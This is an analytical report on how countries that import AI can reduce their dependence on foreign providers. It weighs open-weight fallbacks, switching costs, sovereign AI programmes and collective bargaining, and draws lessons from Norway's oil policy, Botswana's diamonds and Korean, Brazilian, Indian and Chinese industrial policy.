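The economist Allas thinks people underestimate how many substitutes there are. If Madagascar stopped selling vanilla, most of the world would hardly notice, because synthetic vanillin already supplies most of the flavour. Factories can make the same white pigment by two processes, and navies keep old navigation methods in case satellites fail. As a last resort, a country can rebuild an industry it has lost, though that takes years and is very expensive. Allas also cites a McKinsey finding that other supplier countries exist for three quarters of the trade concentrated among a few suppliers.

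An importing country can choose among AI providers, but different alternatives protect it against different dangers. Several American companies sell models of similar quality, so if one raises its prices, a customer can switch to another. That would not help if the American government ordered all of them to stop supplying the country. Chinese providers would be outside American control, but they are subject to the Chinese government.

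A downloaded open-weight model protects against both dangers, because nobody can switch it off remotely. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. At the end of 2026 they are still some months behind, and the best of them are Chinese. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to score well on them. But a country that keeps a copy has a fallback that will not get worse.

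The cost of switching partly determines how far open-weight models hold down a foreign provider's price. In the office-worker example, suppose an open-weight model could do the job for 12,000 a year, including computers and support. Switching to it would add a one-time cost of 15,000 for rewriting instructions, reconnecting databases and testing the results, or 5,000 a year spread over three years. The employer would then switch if the provider charged more than 17,000 a year. Since the provider's own costs are 9,000, it could earn at most 8,000 a year in rent, compared with 31,000 from the expensive service.

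An open model protects an importing country only if it can do the job, and the protection shrinks as switching gets harder. Replacing a chatbot may take an afternoon, but replacing agents that have access to a hospital's records, send its orders and follow rules staff have refined over two years could take months. A government can make switching easier by requiring its own departments to test a second model before they need it.

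Importers also cannot count on a steady supply of new open models, because developers choose whether to publish weights. Alibaba, for example, has kept its largest models closed. Mistral, a French company, also publishes weights, so Europe would not have to rely entirely on Chinese developers. If all developers stopped publishing weights, the copies already in use would keep working but fall further behind closed models.

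Allas's "older technology" is a weaker fallback for AI, because it often means people. A driver can go back to a paper map in a minute, but an insurer that dismissed its claims staff three years ago can't rehire them in a week. The fallback therefore weakens as a country automates more of its work.

### Who controls something the AI industry needs?

A few importing countries supply things the AI industry cannot easily get elsewhere. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the specialised memory used with them.

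China has shown how much this kind of control can achieve. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Some car factories abroad soon ran short of magnets and had to stop production. By July the two governments had reached a truce, and the United States had lifted a recent ban on selling chip-design software to China.

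It is harder for a small ally to do the same. ASML's best machines contain an American-made light source, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China, largely because Washington asked it to. Having a scarce input, which most importers lack, gave the Netherlands a part in the negotiations but also made it a target of American pressure.

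### Do national AI programmes make a country independent?

More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have paid for computing capacity of their own, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The larger programmes are trying to build quite different things.

| Programme | What it set out to provide |
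|---|---|
| India, from 2024 | About $1.25 billion over five years, including cheap access to chips for local researchers and start-ups |
| European Union, from 2025 | A €20 billion fund for up to five very large computing centres |
| South Korea, from 2025 | Chips and data for five domestic teams competing to build national models |
| Switzerland, 2025 | Apertus, an open model built by public universities |
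| Britain, from 2025 | Up to £500 million for a unit that supports domestic AI companies |
| United Arab Emirates, from 2025 | A vast data-centre campus, with OpenAI and other American companies as partners |

Almost all of these depend on American chips. Switzerland trained Apertus on Nvidia processors, and South Korea's government and companies agreed in October 2025 to take more than 260,000 of them. According to a July 2026 report by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarised in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026), commercial "sovereign AI" products from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often leave a country dependent on American technology, giving it more control over where its data is and which laws apply but not over the technology itself.

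Even the legal protection of data has gaps. American law can require a company to hand over data it controls, including data on a server in Paris. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data without France's agreement.

Allas would still see some point in the programmes. She argues that sovereignty is a matter of degree and compares it to insurance, which is worth buying up to a certain price. Her main example is Britain's F-35 fighters. The British government says they have no off switch, but they would gradually become less useful without American software updates and spare parts. Britain accepts that risk because the aircraft are very good and the United States is an ally.

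Suppose Britain has a one in 50 chance each year of being cut off from foreign AI models, and that a cut-off would cost it 1 per cent of GDP, or about $40 billion. The expected loss is $800 million a year. If a domestic backup would prevent half the damage, it is worth up to $400 million a year, or somewhat more to a government that wants to avoid the worst outcomes. If Britain relied on AI so heavily that a cut-off would cost 10 per cent of GDP, the same backup would be worth $4 billion a year. These probabilities are guesses, but they illustrate why a modest programme may be enough now but far too small once the country relies more on AI.

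Allas and the Stanford researchers are therefore answering different questions. A product sold as "sovereign" may be a poor backup even though good backups exist. A data centre in Lyon that runs an American company's closed model would be little use if that company had to withdraw. A smaller one that runs an open model, with spare chips and staff who know how to use it, would keep essential services going. The World Economic Forum also advises countries to invest where they have an advantage and rely on trusted partners for the rest, rather than try to build everything at home.

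### Could importers bargain together?

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that they can preserve a meaningful choice by acting together. The history of oil supports the general idea, since producers won their biggest gains once they made joint demands. Importing countries would also have leverage as a group because customers outside the United States supply somewhere between 30 and 52 per cent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, which no provider could afford to lose.

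Such a group would be difficult to hold together, because each government could do better for itself by leaving in return for early access, a new data centre or a lower tariff. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* describes a similar problem with investment treaties. If no poor country signs one, all of them stay free to change the terms. Once a few sign to attract investors, the rest feel they have to sign too, and all may end up worse off. The United States already negotiates digital trade terms with one country at a time.

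Joint purchasing is less ambitious and has partly worked before. The European Commission bought COVID-19 vaccines for all EU member states and reportedly paid AstraZeneca about half the American price per dose. But in early 2021 the company delivered only about a quarter of the doses it had planned. A joint contract for AI would therefore need to guarantee access as well as a discount.

Oil importers also protected themselves by stockpiling. In 1974, after the Arab embargo, they founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Countries could similarly share a reserve of tested open-weight models and the computers to run them. Using a model does not use it up, so one copy could serve every member, though they would have to keep replacing the chips and adding newer models. The reserve would not win them a share of AI rent,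 but it would weaken threats from a provider or its home state.

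## Which policies kept governments in control of foreign companies and technology?

Norway had oil and Botswana had diamonds that foreign companies wanted. South Korea, Brazil, India and China wanted to make cars, computers and trains, which foreign companies already knew how to make. All six governments tried to keep some control over those companies, but a country that imports AI is more like the last four because it is the buyer. Norway and Botswana are mainly useful as examples of how to tax rent and manage the revenue.

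### How did Norway keep most of its oil money?

In 1962 Phillips Petroleum asked for exclusive rights to any oil in Norway's part of the North Sea. The government refused, settled its sea borders with Britain and Denmark, and set up a licensing system. *State participation and taxation in Norwegian petroleum* (Lund, 2014) describes how officials chose companies on merit and never auctioned licences. They usually put the companies into groups and named one member of each group to run the field. The partners had to share information, and companies that had behaved well could expect better treatment in the next licensing round.

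Norway founded a state oil company, Statoil, in 1972 and gave it shares in licences so it could learn the business. Statoil's partners paid its share of the exploration costs. At the Statfjord field, the government made Mobil work with Statoil and eventually let Statoil take over as operator. Foreign companies also had to offer technology, training or market access to a Norwegian partner, according to Draugen Industriminne's *Development contracts* (2018). Moses, who has co-written a book on Norwegian oil, dates this phase to about 1970–1986 and notes that Norway no longer uses any of its four main tools. Norwegian companies could compete without these tools by the time Norway stopped using them.

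The special petroleum tax, introduced in 1975, raised the total tax rate on oil profits to 75.8 per cent. Valhall Industriminne's *Rows over royalties* reports that the companies protested, and one group abandoned plans for a small field called South-East Tor, but parliament passed the law anyway. The rate reached 85.8 per cent in 1980 and is now 78 per cent. Lund puts the state's total take at between 78 and 91 per cent when its direct shares in some fields are included.

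Companies accept this because the state also bears most of their costs. Suppose a company spends 100 on exploration, with an even chance of finding either nothing or a field worth 300 after all other costs. Without tax, it can expect to gain 50 on average. Under a 78 per cent tax that refunds the same share of losses, the company bears only 22 of the exploration cost and keeps 66 if it succeeds, so it can expect to gain 11 and still has reason to drill. If the state taxed successes but refunded nothing for failures, the company would either keep 44 of a 200 profit or lose 100. It would lose 28 on average, so it would not drill.

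Norway moved towards the first kind of tax gradually, as it grew richer and learned more about its oil. It began with royalties, which take a share of revenue regardless of cost, and started phasing them out in 1986. Since 2005 it has refunded the tax value of exploration losses directly. Lund warns that poorer countries may be unable to afford such refunds, or to convince companies that the money will arrive.

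Norway created a savings fund for its oil revenue in 1990, and by late 2025 the fund held about 2 trillion dollars. The government aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3 per cent a year. The fund invests only abroad, which limits Dutch disease and keeps the country's savings from depending on its own economy.

Britain is a rough guide to what would have happened in Norway without these policies. It also drilled in the North Sea, but it sold its state oil producer in the 1980s and spent its oil revenue instead of saving it. Britain has no comparable fund today, but it remained a democracy. Norway's policies therefore probably explain its savings much better than they explain its politics.

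### Why is Botswana's partnership with De Beers under strain?

Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when De Beers found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence. The government and De Beers formed a joint company, now called Debswana, in 1969. The joint company held the mining rights instead of De Beers, and the government's stake soon rose from 15 to 50 per cent, according to Creamer Media's *Inside diamond mining icons joint ventures between Botswana and De Beers* (2023). The government's share of the profits is larger, at 81 per cent, according to Mining Weekly's *Project We Want More offers more questions than answers*.

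De Beers accepted these terms because it kept diamond prices high by controlling most of the world's supply, which it couldn't do if Botswana sold its stones to someone else. Without the partnership, Botswana would probably have earned much less money by collecting an ordinary royalty. It also helped that Botswana's diamonds lie in deep deposits that need large mines, whereas in Sierra Leone people could dig many diamonds out of riverbeds and smuggle them abroad.

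Botswana's bargain depended on high prices for natural diamonds. Factories can now grow diamonds cheaply, and Chinese demand has fallen. The IMF's *Botswana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) reports that revenue from diamonds and other minerals fell from 13.3 per cent of GDP in the year to March 2023 to 1.9 per cent two years later, and from 46 per cent of government revenue to 7 per cent. The IMF describes the country's financial reserves as "all but depleted", and partly blames years of delay in controlling spending and developing other industries.

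In late 2024, voters removed the party that had governed since independence. This fits the evidence from countries whose oil ran down, though an election has many causes. The new government has less to spend on the higher wages and pensions it promised. The measures it has begun include VAT on digital services.

The government is also trying to own more of the diamond business. In February 2025 it signed an agreement for its own trading company to sell 30 per cent of Debswana's diamonds, rising to 40 per cent after ten years. A provisional version had promised 50 per cent, according to Reuters' *Botswana signs long-delayed diamonds deal with De Beers* (2025). De Beers' majority owner, Anglo American, has put its 85 per cent stake up for sale. Botswana first wanted a controlling stake, according to IDEX Online's *Botswana Closer than Ever to De Beers Deal*. In November 2026 its president said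 it would instead double its holding to 30 per cent as part of a sale to a group of investors. Motseta's *Diamond-rich Botswana says it will increase its stake in De Beers* (2026) reports that this would make Botswana the largest shareholder, but the sale is not yet final.

Observer24's *IMF warns Botswana's increased De Beers stake could risk the economy* reports that the IMF had advised against buying more shares because Botswana is short of money and already relies heavily on diamonds. This is good advice, because if diamond prices stay low, Botswana will lose tax revenue, mining income and the value of its shares at the same time. A bigger stake in De Beers adds to that risk instead of spreading it as Norway's fund does.

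### Do resource rents always weaken the tax system?

Governments with oil or minerals have less reason to build a good tax office. Masi, Savoia and Sen (2024), in *Is there a fiscal resource curse?*, tested whether these governments neglect theirs, using data on 62 developing countries from 1995 to 2015. They measured tax capacity by the share of non-resource tax revenue that came from income taxes. Income taxes are hard to collect, so a high share suggests a capable state. They then compared each country with itself over time.

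The effect of resource wealth on income tax depended on whether courts, parliaments or other bodies could restrain the ruler. Masi and colleagues scored these constraints from 0 to 6. In countries scoring 0, the income tax share fell by about 0.61 percentage points for each percentage point that oil, gas, coal and minerals gained as a share of national wealth. A rise from 5 to 8 per cent of national wealth, for example, would reduce an income tax share of 30 per cent to about 28. The estimated effect shrank as constraints grew stronger and was roughly zero at a score of 4. Wealth from farming and forests, which rulers find harder to seize, had no clear effect at any score.

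Masi and colleagues argue that a ruler who can spend resource money freely uses it to buy support and lets the tax office decay, whereas someone is likely to object if parliament audits the budget. The evidence supports a difference between countries with weak and strong constraints, but the estimates for particular constraint scores are imprecise. The measure of tax capacity, the income tax share, is also flawed, because introducing an effective VAT would lower that share while improving the tax system. Masi and colleagues report that their result holds under extensive checks, including with three other tax measures.

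Their study also cannot explain Botswana. In an earlier version, Masi, Savoia and Sen (2020) noted that their figures for resource rents left out diamonds.

Ross also points out that countries seem to need good institutions to manage a windfall, but windfalls can corrupt those institutions. A government that expects to collect AI rent should therefore strengthen its auditors and tax office before the money arrives.

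### How did South Korea buy technology without selling its companies?

In the 1960s and 1970s South Korea needed foreign money and technology but didn't want foreigners to own its industry. It mostly borrowed the money, because a lender had no say in how a factory was run. Foreign investors generally could not own more than half of a Korean company until 1984. According to K-Developedia, a Korean website about the country's development, loans also let the government direct capital where it wanted.

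Korean companies licensed much of their technology from abroad, and *Adoption of Foreign Technologies in Korean Manufacturing Firms* (Suh, 2015) follows these licences from the 1960s to the 1990s. Officials reviewed the contracts and, for much of the 1970s, generally limited royalties to about 3 per cent of sales and contracts to a few years, so companies had to learn the technology before the licence ran out. State banks also gave low-interest loans to companies that met export targets. A company that had learned little would struggle to sell abroad and could lose its loans.

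Hyundai, for example, licensed engine technology from Mitsubishi after talks with Ford about a joint venture collapsed. It also hired an Italian designer and British engineers, and in 1975 it began making its own car, the Pony. It later became one of the world's largest carmakers. General Motors, which owned half of a rival Korean carmaker, had little interest in developing a new model there. Two companies are limited evidence, but the comparison suggests that Korea might not have developed a carmaker of Hyundai's size if foreign companies had owned its car industry.

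*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Choi and Shim, 2026) has stronger evidence on Korea's subsidies in the 1970s for firms that adopted foreign technology. Firms that adopted the technology did better, and so did other firms nearby. Firms were also more likely to adopt it if their neighbours already had. An economy can therefore get stuck, with each firm waiting for others to go first. In Choi and Shim's model, a temporary subsidy was enough to start adoption, which continued after the subsidy ended. Heavy manufacturing grew from 6 to 13 per cent of Korea's GDP during the programme.

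The model's estimate of what would have happened without the subsidies depends on its assumptions, and Korea's educated workforce and access to the American market would have helped it anyway. The policy was also expensive, and by the early 1980s Korea was one of the developing world's largest debtors and had built more heavy industry than it could use. The government behind the policy was a dictatorship that held down wages and suppressed unions. The debt crisis pushed the government to welcome foreign investors, and Samsung and Hyundai no longer needed protection by the time Korea opened up further. Between 1997 and 2010, it loosened its rules on foreign investment more than any of the 40 countries compared in *Lessons from investment policy reform in Korea*, an OECD study.

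### What did Brazil and India gain by keeping out foreign computers?

Brazil reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian-owned companies in the late 1970s. A 1984 law extended the policy for eight years. IBM could keep making large mainframes in Brazil, but it couldn't sell the cheaper machines that most businesses would soon want.

Dozens of Brazilian companies started making computers, many of them copies of American designs. Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein found in a 1995 study that Brazilian microcomputers improved quickly but never caught up with foreign ones in price and quality. Businesses often paid at least twice the American price, and smuggling was common. The policy also angered the United States. In 1987, after Brazil refused to license Microsoft's operating system, President Reagan announced tariffs on about $105 million of Brazilian goods. Brazil allowed a newer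 version, and the tariffs never took effect.

When the reserve ended in 1992, most of the manufacturers closed or began working with foreign companies, but Brazil kept a strong banking technology industry. High inflation made banks lose money whenever a payment was slow, so they invested heavily in automation and hired local engineers to build it. They would probably have done much of this with imported machines too. Without the reserve, Brazil would have had cheaper computers sooner and somewhat fewer people who could design them.

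A 1973 Indian law required most foreign companies to reduce their ownership of Indian businesses to 40 per cent. IBM, which rented old, refurbished machines to Indian customers, refused and left in 1978. A state company took over maintenance of the machines IBM left behind, and former IBM employees set up a business. Indian companies such as HCL and Wipro began to make smaller computers.

India managed without IBM partly because the computer industry was changing. Joseph Grieco argued in *Between Dependency and Autonomy* (1984) that India gained bargaining power as newer manufacturers entered the market and cheap microprocessors made it easier to build a computer. If India had forced IBM out ten years earlier, it would have had far fewer alternatives.

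IBM's departure may have helped India's software industry, because programmers had to learn to work with many kinds of machine, but it probably didn't create it. Tata Consultancy Services was already exporting software in 1974, and the industry's main advantage was its cheap, English-speaking engineers. The industry grew fastest after India loosened its import rules in the 1980s and 1990s, and IBM returned in 1992. If IBM had stayed, India would probably still have exported software, though IBM might have owned more of the business. The policy also left Indian businesses and universities with fewer and more expensive computers for about a decade.

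### Did China's joint ventures transfer technology?

China let foreign carmakers build cars there only in partnership with a Chinese company, and from 1994 it limited foreign ownership of each venture to half. The government hoped the Chinese partners would learn to make good cars of their own. Foreign companies accepted the terms because they expected to sell millions of cars in China.

The Chinese partners in joint ventures with foreign carmakers earned large profits from selling Volkswagens and Buicks, so they had little reason to develop competing models. A former Chinese industry minister compared the joint-venture policy to opium. BYD and Geely, now among China's most successful carmakers, grew largely outside the joint-venture system. China removed its last limits on foreign ownership of carmakers in 2022.

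*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (2020), by Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues, found that Chinese carmakers tended to be good at the same things as their foreign partners. If Volkswagen's cars had strong engines, for example, its partner's own cars tended to have them too. But knowledge also spread when workers changed jobs and when carmakers shared suppliers, neither of which requires joint ownership. So China would probably have learned a good deal from foreign car factories even if foreigners had owned them outright.

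High-speed trains were a clearer success. In 2004 China's railway ministry invited foreign manufacturers to bid for large orders, on condition that they worked with Chinese companies and taught them to build the trains. The ministry was the only buyer, so Siemens, Alstom, Kawasaki and Bombardier had to compete on how much technology they would share. Chinese companies were soon designing their own trains and competing with these manufacturers abroad. Without these terms, China could still have bought the trains, but its companies would have taken longer to learn to build them on their own.

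Companies and their governments eventually retaliated. The United States cited forced technology transfer when it imposed tariffs on China in 2018. A smaller country would find such tariffs harder to bear.

China applies a similar rule to cloud computing. Microsoft and Amazon license their technology to Chinese companies, which hold the permits, operate the data centres and run the cloud services. The Chinese government therefore controls who runs the services, but the operators don't get everything they would need to develop the next version.

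### How many countries tried the same policies and failed?

People who look for successful policies tend to study successful countries. *How Institutions Affect Development in Resource-Based Economies* (Chirkova, 2017) lists Australia, Botswana, Canada, Chile, Malaysia and Norway as the countries economists usually praise for managing their resources. Some early studies also counted Venezuela, which was rich and democratic in the 1970s, as a success. Economists now consider it a failure, and Botswana may lose its good reputation too if it has many more years like the last three.

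A fairer test of a policy would include every country that used it. Nigeria used most of Norway's policies: it taxed oil profits at up to 85 per cent, held majority stakes in most oil ventures through a state company, and set up savings funds. Politicians soon spent most of the first fund, and the state company became notorious for corruption. Norway, by contrast, had a capable civil service and a parliament that could see where the money went.

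In 1970 Bolivia, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru also agreed to review technology contracts and to make many foreign companies sell majority stakes to local owners. Chile left the group in 1976, the others relaxed the rules in 1987, and none of them industrialised as Korea did. Companies in these countries sold mainly to protected domestic markets, so they could survive without learning much. Export targets may therefore have mattered more to Korea's success than its limits on foreign ownership.

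Masi and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their sample includes failures as well as successes, but they study institutions, which a government cannot introduce as easily as a tax. Ross wrote in 2015 that researchers had given a great deal of attention to the resource curse and "virtually none" to solutions. Governments had tried savings funds, publishing their accounts and paying oil money directly to citizens, but nobody had systematically tested which of these worked, or where. Norway and Korea are evidence that a policy can work in favourable conditions, so the main question for AI is whether those conditions are present.

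### Which of these policies would work for AI?

| Policy | What made it work | Is that true of imported AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's licences and state oil company | Companies had to come to Norway for the oil | Only for data centres that want the country's land or power |
| Norway's tax on profits | The profits arose in Norway, where officials could check the costs | No |
| Norway's savings fund | Large public revenue and the discipline to save it | Only if the country can collect AI rent |
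| Botswana's joint venture | De Beers needed Botswana's diamonds to control the market | No |
| Checks on the ruler | They existed before the money arrived | Yes in most rich democracies, less often elsewhere |
| Korea's ownership limits | Foreign companies wanted to own factories in Korea | No, because a provider can sell from abroad |
| Korea's subsidies for learning | Foreign companies sold technology that local engineers could master | Yes for open-weight models, hardly at all for closed ones |
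| Brazil's reserved market | Customs officers could stop most computers at the border | Partly, since a government can block a service but users may get round it |
| India's break with IBM | The old machines still worked and other suppliers were available | Only for customers who can switch to another model |
| China's joint ventures | Foreign companies badly wanted to sell there | Perhaps for the European Union |

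Norway's tax would be difficult to copy even if a foreign provider agreed to it. An importing country would have to let the provider deduct a share of its costs, most of which arise in California, and it could not check them by inspecting local operations, as Norway can with oil rigs. It might also have to pay the provider when the provider made a loss. If a country with 2 per cent of Anthropic's sales had applied Norway's rules to its share of the company's operating loss for the third quarter of 2026, it would have owed the company almost $9 million. A digital services tax avoids this, but it resembles the royalties that Norway abandoned because they discouraged production.

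An importing country can still use a fund to hedge against the cost of AI, which Norway did not need to do. If its pension funds own shares in foreign AI companies and chip makers, those shares should gain value when AI rents rise and the country pays the most for AI. Botswana's stake in De Beers has the opposite effect, because its value falls when the country's other income does. Buying shares would not give a government control over the companies, and a price war could make the shares a bad investment, though it would also make AI cheaper for the country.

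Reserving the market for local AI companies would now do less economic damage than Brazil's reserve for computer makers did. Brazilian manufacturers had to copy American computers part by part, while a local AI company can start from an open-weight model that is only some months behind the best. But every firm that needed the newest models would be at a disadvantage, and the American government would probably retaliate. Limiting the reserve to a few public services, where security matters more than having the latest model, would avoid most of these problems.

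Few countries have a large enough market to demand a joint venture, and a provider might not hand over a closed model even to China. The railway ministry's method is easier to copy, because a national health service or tax office is often the only large buyer of its kind in the country. Before it signs, it can require the provider to train local staff, let a local company run the service, and keep records in a form that works with rival models. These terms would make it easier to leave the provider later, though no one would learn from them how to build a frontier model.

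Korea's subsidies for learning are the most promising policy for most importing countries, provided they pay for work that teaches local engineers how models work. Subsidising subscriptions to closed models sends more money abroad and teaches those engineers little. Providers' terms also generally forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competitor. Local engineers can run and adapt open-weight models, although developers rarely publish everything needed to train one from scratch.

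In the earlier example, the one-time cost of switching to an open-weight model allowed the foreign provider to charge up to 17,000 a year. If the government paid that cost, the provider could charge no more than 12,000, and its maximum rent would fall from 8,000 to 3,000. Some providers would cut their prices to keep their customers, so the government would not have to pay for those customers to switch. If the spillovers that Choi and Shim found in Korean factories also occur with AI, the first firms to switch would train engineers who could then help other firms switch more cheaply, so the subsidy could be temporary.
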